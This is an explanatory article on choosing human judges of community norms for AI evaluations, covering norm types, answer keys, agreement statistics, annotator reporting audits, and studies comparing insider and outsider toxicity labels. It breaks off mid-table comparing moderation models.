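# Who counts as an expert judge of a community's norms in AI evaluation

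## What is a community norm, and who can judge it?

A community norm is a group's shared standard for what is acceptable, as distinct from one member's private preference. People who build AI systems often want them to respect such standards. For example, a moderation tool should leave up posts that a forum's members consider fine, and an assistant should not recommend a gift that the recipient's family would find insulting. To check whether a system does this, an evaluator needs a judge to decide what the norm is in each test case, and then compares the system's output with that decision. Evaluators have used members of the group, trained researchers, paid strangers, records of the group's own votes and other AI models as judges, and these judges often disagree.

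Suppose a gay man posts in a forum for gay men and greets the other regulars with a reclaimed slur, a slur for gay men that many of them have taken over and use about themselves. One of the regulars reads the greeting as affection. A moderator deletes it because the site's written rules list the word. A crowdworker, who is paid per task through an online platform, sees the text without knowing who wrote it or where, and marks it as hate speech. A toxicity classifier, a model that scores text for abusiveness, would probably rate it as abusive too. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) ran 100 posts containing the n-word through one such classifier, Perspective API, and every post scored at least 0.40 out of 1 for "identity attack".

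It is natural to ask which of the four got it right, but they may not have been answering the same question.

### Four questions that sound alike

An evaluator who asks whether the greeting fits the forum's norms might want to know what members do, what they privately approve of, what they think other members expect, or what the rules are.

What people do can easily differ from what they approve of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, called what most people do a descriptive norm and what most people approve or disapprove of an injunctive norm. In one of their experiments, they put handbills under the windshield wipers of cars in a hospital garage and watched whether the returning drivers dropped them on the floor. When the garage was clean, 11% did, compared with 41% when the experimenters had littered it. When a passer-by had just drawn attention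 to the floor by dropping a handbill, the figures were 6% and 54%. The experimenters had changed only the evidence of other people's behavior, and presumably few drivers in either the clean or the littered garage approved of littering.

Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who works on social norms, divides approval further into personal normative beliefs, which are what someone thinks people should do, and normative expectations, which are what that person thinks *others* think people should do. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) applies this distinction to survey questions about child marriage. It proposes asking a father whether it is good that some girls marry before 18, then asking him how many of 100 older men in his community think it is good. The same approach works for the forum, as shown below with invented figures.

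| What the evaluator wants to know | Usual name | How to find out | Answer in the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members do | Descriptive norm | Count how many regulars greet others with the word | 70 of 100 |
| What members privately approve of | Personal normative belief | "Is it all right to greet members with this word?" | 40 of 100 say yes |
| What members think other members expect | Normative expectation | "Out of 100 members, how many think it is all right?" | The average guess is 80 |
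| What the rules say | Codified rule | Read the rules | The rules ban slurs |

On these figures, a model that allows the greeting is consistent with how members behave and what they believe about each other, but it contradicts most members' private view and breaks the written rule. An evaluator who reports that the model "got it wrong" has treated one row of the table as the norm, perhaps without noticing.

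Studies have found gaps between people's private views and others' guesses about them. Bicchieri and her coauthors describe an experiment in which one player divided $10 with another, and could split it evenly, keep $8, or let a coin decide between those two. Of the receiving players, 52% called the coin flip fair. The dividing players guessed 79% on average, even though a correct guess earned them a dollar. The coin flip favored them, so wishful thinking may explain some of the difference. *The Rules We Live By* (2006), a chapter by Bicchieri, describes an error in the opposite direction. Every landlord whom researchers interviewed in Oregon in the early 1970s was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Social scientists call it pluralistic ignorance when a norm survives because people misread each other like this.

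Bicchieri's formal definition, in the same chapter, ties social norms to expectations. A rule is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population knows that the rule exists and applies to the situation, and prefers to follow it on the condition that enough others follow it and enough others expect them to. Some people also need to believe that others might punish a lapse. Private approval is not a condition, so a norm can exist even if most members dislike it. An evaluator who polls members about their own views and averages the answers could miss such a norm.

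The definition is narrower than ordinary usage because it covers only situations in which people's interests partly conflict. Bicchieri counts rules of etiquette as conventions instead. Much of what AI evaluators test is etiquette, so the looser definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* suits them better, since it covers a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden.

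Codified rules differ from social norms. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) describes a legal norm as specifying whom it binds, under what conditions and with what penalty, while social norms are often unspoken and nobody can date their origin. A moderator can enforce a forum's ban on slurs without knowing anything about its regulars, and so can a model with the rules in its instructions.

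Keeping the questions apart takes little effort. *Nurses' Attitudes and Clinical Judgment on Skin Disinfection Before Subcutaneous Injection*, a 2025 survey, used four one-line items to ask about a single habit: whether nurses should always disinfect the skin, whether most nurses nearby think so, whether most of them do it, and whether the respondent would reprimand a colleague who didn't.

### From verdicts to an answer key

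Annotation turns people's verdicts into a test. Researchers collect items, such as posts or short descriptions of behavior, and ask each rater to give each item a label from a fixed list. Raters differ, so the researchers then merge the labels. The simplest method is a majority vote, but researchers can also average the labels or bring in a third person when two raters disagree. The merged labels, which many papers call gold labels or ground truth, are the answer key, and the evaluator scores a model by how often it matches them.

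If three of five people label the greeting "hateful" and two label it "acceptable", the answer key records "hateful", just as it would if all five had agreed. A model that answers "acceptable" is marked wrong, even though two of the five gave the same answer. If a regular from the forum replaced one of the three, the recorded answer might change to "acceptable".

*NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains 155,000 norms gathered from crowdworkers in the United States. Each worker received a setting and a behavior, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and described circumstances in which the behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. "Expected" covered both what duty requires and what people anticipate with high probability, so the label combines injunctive and descriptive norms. When other raters checked the entries, a majority judged only around half of them fully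 correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differences in what raters knew about the world. For example, one rater, probably familiar with the tradition, marked honoring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, while another, who did not know the tradition, marked it as unexpected.

The Cambodian item shows why it matters who the raters are. An insider is a judge who belongs to the group whose norms are in question (some papers say "in-group annotator"), and an outsider is one who does not. Some outsiders have training. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can tell universal norms from culture-specific ones, used two trained annotators for its human check, both with a background in cross-cultural language research and advanced English. A person could have this expertise without belonging to any of the cultures whose norms appear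 in the test.

"Crowdworker" describes how someone came to the task, not whether they belong to the community, so a crowdworker can be an insider for one item and an outsider for the next. Membership depends on where the evaluator draws the boundary of the group. Bicchieri defines a norm relative to a population, so the same rule can be a norm in one population and not in another. A gay man who has never visited the forum is an insider for questions about gay men but an outsider for questions about the forum.

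### Two ways to put the question

Even with the raters settled, the evaluator has to choose what to ask them. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, studied toxicity ratings with two wordings:

| Direct judgment | Perspective-taking |
|---|---|
| "Do you find this comment toxic?" | "What percentage of {females, males, non-binary people} would find this comment toxic?" |

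In a direct judgment, raters report their own verdict. In perspective-taking, they estimate how a named group would judge the item. Amin and colleagues write the quantity behind both questions as

f\*(x, g) = E[Y_h(x)], with h drawn at random from group g,

where x is the comment, h is a member of the group, and Y_h(x) is that member's own verdict, between 0 and 1. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, f\* for women is 0.6. Direct judgments from members sample this number, and a perspective-taker guesses at it. For their answer key the researchers therefore averaged direct judgments from at least 50 members of the relevant group per comment, and they scored a separate pool of perspective-takers against that average. The direct raters were crowdworkers and insiders at once.

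The wording is decisive for outsiders because their honest answers to the direct question are evidence about themselves. Only the perspective-taking question requires them to say anything about the group.

Bicchieri's distinction makes the case of insiders less clear-cut. Amin and colleagues' key measures private verdicts, and a member's guess about other members is a less direct way to learn those. But if the evaluator wants to measure normative expectations, the guesses are themselves the data. In the invented forum, a member who says that 80 of 100 members approve of the greeting overestimates private approval by 40 points but accurately reports what members believe about one another.

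### Agreement beyond chance

Before trusting an answer key, researchers usually check how far the raters agreed. Raw percentages mislead, because two raters who both favor one label will often coincide by luck. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa, for two raters, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives as

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the share of items on which the raters agreed and P_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them uses each label.

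A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between raters, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters disagree systematically. For example, two raters might label 100 forum posts and agree that 70 are acceptable and 10 are unacceptable. They disagree on the other 20, with each rater calling a different ten acceptable. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater used "acceptable" 80% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If both raters had used the two labels equally often and still agreed on 80 posts, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60.

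Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure, calculated as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is common in studies of subjective material because it works with any number of raters and with missing labels. Researchers often describe ranges of these coefficients as "moderate" or "substantial", but as James notes, they have never fully agreed on the cut-offs.

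Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. If two outsiders flag every post that contains a slur and no others, they will agree perfectly (a kappa of 1), but both will be wrong about every post that uses the slur as a friendly greeting.

### Human baselines and human ceilings

Many benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, come with a human score. A human baseline is a human score offered for comparison. It can show that people are able to do the task at all, and it gives readers some sense of whether 70% is good. A human ceiling is a human score that the evaluator treats as the highest a model could be expected to reach.

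The usual argument for a ceiling on how well a model can match human judgments is that a model cannot be expected to agree with everyone when people disagree with each other. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates this ceiling by drawing one person's answers at random from those available, measuring how well they match everyone's pooled answers, and averaging the result over 1,000 repeats. The paper adds that models may exceed the ceiling because it is an estimate. *ABACUS* (2026), an image-editing benchmark, uses the rate at which two annotators agreed when counting objects in the same pictures. That rate was 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the automatic evaluator.

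A model can agree with the majority of human raters more than the raters agree with each other. Under the heading "A human ceiling", *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports that four people who graded 168 images had an average pairwise kappa of 0.531, while a model grading the same images reached 0.729 against their majority. A majority is steadier than any one of its members, so a model that tracks what the four have in common can match it more closely. Against each person separately, the model scored between 0.532 and 0.581, about the same as the humans scored against each other. James also passes on the advice not to treat agreement between raters as a hard limit on performance.

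A more mundane weakness of human baselines is that they depend on how people took the test. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 benchmarks that ask questions about images. They found no human baseline in 52 of them, and another 28 or so gave a human score without the number of participants. In their own experiment, 13 of 20 models outscored people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only 6 outscored people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. They recommend the second set-up but call its result "a standardized reference, not a human ceiling", because people who could zoom in might do better.

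Anyone with enough time and a large enough screen could check the answers to their questions. But more time would not have helped the rater who had never heard of the Cambodian custom, so in a test of norms, the raters' membership in the group is as much a part of the protocol as viewing time is in a test of vision.

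## Whom do AI evaluations use as judges of a group's norms?

AI researchers often call their human judges experts without saying what makes them so. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers that describe building all or part of a machine-learning system and that mention experts or non-experts. In 51 of the papers they found no explicit criterion for who counted as an expert, although anything more specific than a phrase like "an expert in the field" would have qualified. Where they could, they then inferred a criterion from other details. For example, one team had tried out its software on "experts in biology" who were three graduate students and an undergraduate, so they inferred that the criterion was college coursework. For 29 papers they could find no obvious criterion.

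The criteria that researchers stated or implied were mostly a job in the field (31 papers), a degree or certificate (30) and time spent working in the field (20). Some papers used more than one. The list of codes has no entry for lived experience, meaning what people know from belonging to a group or going through something themselves. Díaz and Smith conclude that machine-learning researchers rarely look for knowledge gained outside formal education and professional certification.

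Some of this is reasonable because many of the papers dealt with medicine, engineering or fraud, and board certification is a good reason to trust a dermatologist about skin. But there is no such credential for knowing a forum's norms. The experts also had little say over the task. Most supplied labels or facts, and they helped decide what a system should predict or how people should use it in only four cases. A regular of the gay men's forum might well object to a form that offers only "hateful" and "acceptable", but couldn't change it if hired only to fill it in.

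The review has a large gap because Díaz and Smith searched dblp, a computer science bibliography that searches only titles. They missed every paper that used experts without mentioning them in the title. This is a guess, but authors who put "domain expert" in a title probably define the term more carefully than most, so 51 out of 112 may understate the problem. Díaz and Smith call their findings a snapshot.

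### What language researchers report about their raters

A newer and larger audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), covers research on language. It includes 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025 at the field's main venues whose title or abstract contains one of 34 phrases, such as "human evaluation". These papers contain 2,667 annotation tasks, where a task is one set of instructions applied to one set of data. The audit counts tasks because a single paper may use specialists for one and crowdworkers for another.

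A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper and filled in a form with 26 entries per task. To test the model, the researchers coded 41 papers by hand and settled their disagreements. The model matched the settled answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61) about as well as two people matched each other (0.59).

| Detail about the raters | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| Where they came from | 90.4% |
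| Level of expertise | 86.5% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training for the task | 18.7% |
| Country of residence | 13.9% |
| Gender | 6.2% |
| Age | 5.4% |
| Political orientation | 0.6% |

(The last four figures follow from the paper's counts.)

The top two rows make reporting look more thorough than it is. A task counts as reporting where its raters came from if the paper names even a broad source, such as crowdworkers (31% of tasks), the paper's own authors (9%) or another group, such as students or colleagues (47%). The figure for expertise includes 1,061 tasks that the model coded as needing no special knowledge. Only 1,245 tasks, or 47%, state a level of expertise.

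Whether a task needs special knowledge is a judgment call, and the human coders agreed on expertise only 52% of the time. The model's instructions include a worked example that codes hate speech labeling by crowdworkers as needing no specialized knowledge. By that standard, judging the greeting with the reclaimed slur would need none either.

None of the 26 entries records whether raters belonged to the group whose language or norms they were judging. Gender, nationality and political orientation come closest, but few papers report them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked separately at papers on subjective and social language, such as hate speech, stance and humor, where a rater's background matters most. Those papers reported native-speaker status somewhat more often than other papers, but they were no more thorough overall and more often left expertise unstated. Papers also gave less detail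 about people who evaluated a model's output than about people who built a dataset. The true reporting rates may be lower still, because the search was more likely to find papers that draw attention to their human raters.

### How three recent projects chose their judges

Three recent projects tried to fit language models to particular online communities or to test how well models fit them. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) trained models to write answers suited to a given subreddit, a forum on Reddit. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested models on 6,919 Reddit communities. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) trained models for eating-disorder support communities and for Russian-language communities that document a conflict. All three took their main data from the communities' own behavior, such as votes and replies, and used human judges for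 a smaller check.

| Project | Judges | What they had to decide | What they saw | Membership check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Three or more crowdworkers per subreddit, chosen by traits such as gender or politics | Which of two answers would get more upvotes in this subreddit | The post and both answers; newcomers also browsed the subreddit | Judges rated their own familiarity, and 58% were at least occasional users |
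| Lin and Wei | Three "expert annotators" proficient in English and familiar with internet culture | Which of two answers better fits a profile of the community | The profile, the user's query and both answers | None stated |
| Gerard and Volkova | Three "domain experts" per community | Which response is more relevant and more authentic | Responses to the same prompt, with 200 examples in all | None stated in the main text |

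None of the three asked judges for a direct judgment. Kumar and colleagues asked for pure perspective-taking. They instructed judges to ignore their own preferences and, if stuck, to imagine the most typical member of the subreddit and ask which answer that person would upvote. The researchers say they would ideally have asked the members themselves, but that recruiting enough from every subreddit proved challenging. Instead they used Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, to find people who resembled members. All judges had to live in the US or the UK, speak English as a primary language and use Reddit. Judges for r/AskWomen also had to be women, and judges for r/Conservative had to describe their politics as conservative.

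The judges then rated how well they knew the subreddit. Only 13% used it daily, and 42% were new to it. The researchers asked newcomers to browse its posts and comments for five to ten minutes, paying attention to the upvotes. Agreement averaged 0.36 on Fleiss's kappa, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters, and ranged from 0.26 for r/povertyfinance to 0.58 for r/History.

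Even these figures probably overstate how much the raters agreed. When agreement on a batch was very low, the researchers suspected careless work and added more raters. Whenever a batch had more than three raters, they kept the three who agreed most. This removes people who click at random, but it could also remove the one regular in a group of newcomers if the newcomers share the same wrong impression of the community.

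Lin and Wei's human judges did not need to know anything about the communities, because they were to rely only on a profile of each one. A language model had written the profiles by summarizing each community's popular posts and comments, and one version of its instructions required exactly three bullet points of at most 15 words each. The judges checked a panel of three AI models that compares answers from the models under test. The panel's majority verdict matched the human label 97% of the time when the humans had picked a winner and 90% when they had called a tie.

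This is good evidence that people and models read a profile in the same way, but not that the profile describes the community accurately. If the profile omits that regulars use a slur affectionately, both the humans and the models will mark down an answer that uses it, and nobody in the process will be able to notice the mistake.

Gerard and Volkova do not explain in their main text what made someone a domain expert. They mention that clinical experts and medical professionals helped to curate the eating-disorder data, so the judges may have had a similar background. But "authentic" meant consistent with the community's usual tone, framing and way of interacting. A clinician may know which replies could harm someone with an eating disorder without knowing which ones sound like a regular member wrote them. It is even less clear what counted as expertise for the Russian-language communities.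 It could have been fluency in Russian, knowledge of the conflict or years of reading the posts, and people chosen on these different grounds might judge the replies quite differently.

The word "expert" is not very informative. In CommunityBench, it means someone who knows the internet, who may or may not belong to the group.

### Why a demographic filter is not membership

Of the three projects, only Kumar and colleagues report how well their judges knew the communities, and they acknowledge using stand-ins. But their filters select judges by traits such as political views and gender rather than by membership in the community. The filters would have accepted a British conservative who uses Reddit only to talk about gardening as a judge of r/Conservative, and rejected a man who had read r/AskWomen every day for ten years as a judge of that community, though he would probably predict its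 votes better than a woman who was new to it.

People learn a forum's norms by spending time there, and forums that attract similar people can have quite different norms. Kumar and colleagues note that two subreddits in their data, r/AskHistorians and r/History, contain similar questions, but the first requires detailed academic answers with cited sources and the second does not enforce such rules. Questions about age, gender or politics would probably not distinguish the regulars of one subreddit from those of the other.

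Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) point out in *CrowdWorkSheets* that relevant lived experience does not always follow demographic lines. It did for Amin and colleagues' question about women, where filtering judges by gender also checked that they belonged to the group. But when the group is a forum, filtering for a trait that many members happen to share does not check whether a judge is a member.

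For a stricter check, an evaluator could ask raters how long they have used the forum or ask to see their posting history. Raters could easily lie about how long they have used it, and showing their posting history would mean giving up their anonymity, which some members of an eating-disorder forum would surely refuse to do.

### Why researchers use outsiders anyway

Finding community members to act as judges is probably a bigger problem than paying them. Kumar and colleagues paid at least $15 an hour and expected about one comparison a minute, or 25 cents per judgment. At that rate, three judgments on each of CommunityBench's 12,149 items would cost roughly $9,000. But using three members from each of its 6,919 communities would mean finding more than 20,000 people and confirming that they belong. Trained judges are also scarce and cost far more. Kunilovskaya and colleagues put the staff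 time for hand-coding their 41 papers at about €6,300, or roughly €150 per paper.

Outsiders also make it easier to apply one standard throughout. If strict regulars judge one forum and lenient regulars judge another, a model's scores on the two are hard to compare. A fixed panel of outsiders brings the same habits to both. Sometimes the evaluator also wants judges to set aside their own experience. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a dataset meant to capture a platform's written policies. A careful outsider can apply those policies by reading them.

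Gerard and Volkova give the most serious reason, which is that asking people in an eating-disorder community to rate posts about eating disorders raises problems of consent and might retraumatize them. Gerard and Volkova also warn that external annotators may misrepresent what a community considers appropriate. Díaz and colleagues raise the same worry about trauma in an invented case study. A team building a toxicity dataset picks raters who have experienced online harassment because it expects them to be better at recognizing abuse, but it has to warn them that the work may bring back past trauma.

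Giving the material to outsiders protects the group's members but exposes the outsiders to it instead. Díaz and colleagues describe crowdworkers who could not tell beforehand that a job contained violent or sexual material and had signed agreements that barred them from talking about it afterwards, even to get support. In the surveys they cite, median pay on such platforms was around $2 an hour. An evaluator who uses outsiders to spare a vulnerable group should therefore also count the harm to the raters.

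### Writing down who judged

CrowdWorkSheets is a questionnaire for people who build datasets with crowdworkers. Its 25 questions are grouped by stage of work: setting the task, selecting annotators, choosing a platform, analyzing the labels, and releasing and maintaining the dataset. The questions cover the exact instructions, the pay, any patterns of disagreement, and how individual answers became the final labels.

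The questions on selecting annotators bear most directly on norms. One is "Are there certain perspectives that should be privileged?", with a follow-up on how the builders sought those perspectives out. For another, the builders consider which communities a model trained on the data might affect and then answer, "Are these communities represented in your annotator pool?" Kumar and colleagues' paper provides most of the information needed to answer that question, including the awkward figure of 42% newcomers. CommunityBench doesn't provide enough to answer it.

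Díaz and colleagues warn that publishing demographic details can make annotators identifiable. The risk is presumably greater in a small forum, where "a woman over 60 who joined in 2015" might describe only one person. Reporting totals for the whole panel instead avoids most of this risk.

It is also unclear how much a questionnaire changes what researchers report. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist that includes questions for authors about their data and annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial jump in reporting when it arrived. Reporting had been improving since 2018 and continued to improve afterwards, but more slowly. They suggest the checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading.

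They reproduce passages from a paper by Haber and colleagues (2023), on detecting online attacks in several languages, as a model of thorough reporting. Haber and colleagues recruited 14 annotators through a freelancing site, then screened and trained them. They report that 11 were Indonesian, two were Malaysian and one preferred not to say, and they also give the annotators' ages, genders, ethnicities and languages. Twelve were native or near-native speakers of Indonesian, but only six had at least intermediate Malay, so readers can see that the labels for Malay comments need checking before use.

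## How differently do insiders and outsiders label the same material?

Knowing who the raters were matters only if other raters would have given different labels. Several teams have tested this by having insiders and outsiders label the same items. In some experiments the two groups gave nearly the same labels, but in one the choice of group changed which algorithm ranked first.

### An answer key from psychologists and one from crowdworkers

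Sen, Giesel and colleagues (2015), in *Turkers, Scholars, "Arafat" and "Peace"*, studied how people judge the relatedness of two concepts. Search tools use algorithms that estimate relatedness, and researchers score these algorithms against human ratings. The team collected 7,921 ratings from 39 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 72 scholars, on a scale from 0 (not related) to 4 (strongly related). Some pairs were general knowledge, such as "plane" and "car", while others came from history, biology or psychology, such as "cognition" and "acculturation". A psychologist counted as an expert on the psychology pairs but as an ordinary scholar on the history pairs.

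On general knowledge, crowdworkers and scholars ranked the pairs almost identically. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.91, close to the 0.94 that Sen and colleagues estimated for two samples from a single group. But the two groups differed widely on a few pairs. Crowdworkers rated "Arafat" and "peace" 0.33 on average, while scholars rated the pair 2.38. Sen and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect that controversy about Arafat played a part.

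Crowdworkers and experts disagreed more about the specialist pairs. The correlation between their ratings fell to 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 within a group. Crowdworkers called a specialist pair completely unrelated 18% of the time, and experts only 4% of the time. Crowdworkers gave "sexuality" and "African history" an average rating of 0.60, while experts gave the pair 2.80, presumably because the historians could think of research that connects the two. Crowdworkers were also less sure of themselves. When the survey repeated a specialist pair, their second rating differed from their first by 0.54 points on average, about twice as much as the experts' did.

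Sen and colleagues then trained and tested three algorithms on each group's ratings. One of them, which combines several simpler methods, did best of the three on crowdworkers' ratings of the specialist pairs but worst on psychologists' ratings of the 50 psychology pairs. Its correlation with the psychologists' ratings was 0.22, compared with 0.67 for crowdworkers' ratings of the same 50 pairs. A company building a search tool for psychologists could have chosen the wrong algorithm by testing on crowdworkers' ratings.

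The result is striking, but each specialist pair had only about nine expert ratings. A standard test of the difference between the two correlations just missed significance (p = 0.06), although a test comparing the errors pair by pair was highly significant. Historians and biologists showed no such collapse. The two simpler algorithms also swapped places between the general and the specialist pairs, but they did so for every group of raters, so that change came from the material rather than the judges.

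Relatedness is a matter of knowledge rather than of what a group finds acceptable, but judging a norm often takes knowledge too, which can include knowing the group's language. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compares how insiders and outsiders label emotions in texts that include African American Vernacular English, and reports significant differences for some emotions.

### Activists, amateurs and raters from the groups under discussion

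In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) compared labels from feminist and antiracist activists with labels from amateurs not selected for expertise. The amateurs were more likely than the activists to label content as racist or sexist. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) call the amateurs' additional labels mistakes, which is fair only if the activists' labels are correct.

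Activists are not quite insiders either. They have thought hard about racism and sexism, but they may not belong to the group a post is about or speak as its members do. Goyal and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues, who later found that a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged tweets in language associated with Black speakers as sexist nearly twice as often as those in language associated with White speakers. Someone could judge sexism well in general and still misread a dialect. A Chicago project examined this kind of misreading by comparing local domain experts with students.

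Goyal and colleagues instead selected raters by identity, forming three pools of American crowdworkers: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people and a third neither. Raters judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. They also judged whether it contained an insult, a threat, profanity or an attack on someone's identity.

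On average, the pools barely differed. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, a statistically significant but tiny difference. If LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 19.3% toxic. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly in how often they called comments toxic. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds of seeing one were 0.714 times those of the African American pool, but African American raters were slightly less likely than the control pool to see an insult.

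A small average difference between rater pools can hide large disagreements on individual comments that cancel out. On about 12% of comments, a specialized pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point scale, and the specialized pool's rating was higher about as often as it was lower. For example, four of the five control raters found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did. All five control raters flagged a sarcastic remark that a suspect was "not brown enough" for people to call him a terrorist, while no African American rater did. In the other direction, every African American rater and no control rater flagged a comment that pointedly added that a killer was black and his victims white.

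The control raters seem to have reacted to the topic in the first two examples and missed an insinuation in the third. But Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, and with only five raters in each group, some gaps of a point or more would appear even between two groups drawn from the same pool.

They also report that 71% of the comments with large gaps mention an identity, compared with about 50% of those with no gap, and conclude that specialized raters matter most for such comments. That seems right, but the contrast is weaker than it looks because, by design, about two-thirds of all the comments mentioned one of the two groups. In a random selection, the share would be only slightly below 71%.

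Two features of the study's design may have made the rater pools look more alike than they are. First, every rater had to match the researchers' answers on at least 75% of a screening test, and the recruiting company then took the highest scorers. The test left out ambiguous items about the two groups, but it still favored people who already shared the researchers' idea of toxicity. Second, the overall odds seem to cover all 25,500 comments, although an African American rater is an insider for only about a third of them.

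The choice of rater pool affected models trained on the labels. Goyal and colleagues trained one model per pool and measured how reliably each ranked toxic comments above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On HateCheck, a published test of hate speech detection, the LGBTQ pool's model did best, scoring 0.79 to the control pool's 0.75 and the African American pool's 0.71. On a test set drawn from the same kind of news comments, the LGBTQ pool's model did worst, scoring 0.87 while the other two scored 0.90 and 0.91. Neither test set had an answer key from raters selected by identity, so it is hard to say which model is best for the people the comments are about.

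### ModelCitizens

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. The dataset contains 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. The researchers recruited 828 raters in the United States through Prolific and collected about 40,000 ratings. Each post received six, three from members of the group it was about and three from other people. Raters scored each post from 1 (not toxic at all) to 5 (extremely toxic).

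There are fewer distinct statements than posts because the same statement can appear up to three times, once alone and twice in conversation. The researchers began with 2,520 statements from ToxiGen, an earlier collection of machine-written remarks about minorities. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a hostile and a harmless Reddit-style conversation around each statement, and kept the 4,302 versions that passed a check by insiders.

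Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Suvarna and colleagues give no formula for this figure, but they say they labelled scores above 3 as toxic and the rest as not toxic. Presumably they combined each panel's three ratings into one score, applied the cut-off and counted the posts on which the two labels differed. They don't say how they combined the ratings, but the method can change the label. Ratings of 5, 3 and 3 have a mean of 3.67, which is toxic, but a median of 3, which isn't. The cut-off also counts panel scores of 1 and 3 as agreement, but scores of 3 and 3.3 as disagreement.

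The researchers call a disagreement *missed harm* when insiders label a post toxic and outsiders don't, and *amplified harm* when outsiders label it toxic and insiders don't. Both names are accurate only if the insiders are right.

| Group the post is about | More common disagreement | Agreement among all raters (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Amplified harm | 0.47 |
| Jewish people | Amplified harm | 0.41 |
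| Mexican people | Roughly balanced | 0.40 |
| Latino people | Roughly balanced | 0.34 |
| Muslim people | Roughly balanced | 0.34 |
| Black people | Amplified harm | 0.32 |
| Asian people | Missed harm | 0.32 |
| LGBTQ+ people | Amplified harm | 0.30 |

Posts about Black and LGBTQ+ people had the most disagreement overall. Suvarna and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Americans may have become especially sensitive to remarks about some groups, so outsiders overestimate the harm. Alternatively, outsiders who are unsure whether a remark would hurt someone else may flag it because overlooking an insult to a minority feels worse than flagging a harmless comment.

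Neither explanation covers posts about Asian people, whom outsiders were more likely to underprotect. Perhaps many Americans hear stereotypes about Asians as jokes or even compliments, while Asian people are tired of them. Adding an invented conversation to these posts reduced missed harm, which offers some support for this guess, since it suggests outsiders had needed a hint that the remark was hostile. But context did not always bring outsiders closer to insiders. Adding a conversation also reduced missed harm for posts about LGBTQ+ people, but increased it for most of the other groups.

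### How much of the disagreement comes from small panels?

The agreement coefficients in the table, from 0.30 to 0.47, are ordinary for toxicity data, but they mean that individual raters often disagreed. Suvarna and colleagues calculated them across all the raters for a group, so the coefficients don't show whether insiders agreed more with one another than with outsiders. Chance and colleagues object more generally that comparing insiders with outsiders hides the differences among insiders.

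When individuals disagree this much, two panels of three will often reach different verdicts even if their members come from the same population. Suppose insiders and outsiders did not differ, raters called 40% of posts toxic (the share in the dataset), and their agreement on toxic-or-not labels was 0.36, the average of the eight coefficients. By a rough calculation, if each post's six raters were split at random into two panels, the panels' majority labels would differ on about a fifth of the posts. The exact share depends on how many posts are close calls.

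So most of the 27.5% could come from using small panels. A new panel of three insiders would also disagree with the original insiders on many posts, so the figure doesn't mean that outsiders get more than a quarter of posts wrong.

There is still good evidence of a real difference between insiders and outsiders. Random disagreement would produce as much missed harm as amplified harm, but for several groups one was clearly more common than the other. The distributions of insiders' and outsiders' ratings also differed significantly (p < 0.01). Measuring how often insiders contradict other insiders would have separated this difference from ordinary disagreement between raters, but it would have required more than three insiders per post.

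### Moderation tools against insiders' labels

Suvarna and colleagues also tested ten existing models against the insiders' labels on a test set of 669 posts. The table shows six of these models and LlamaCitizen, a small model the team trained on the rest of the dataset. Accuracy is the share of posts a model labeled the same way the insiders did. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 100, falls when a model misses toxic posts or flags harmless ones.

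| Model | Accuracy (%) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58.6 | 20.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 69.0 |
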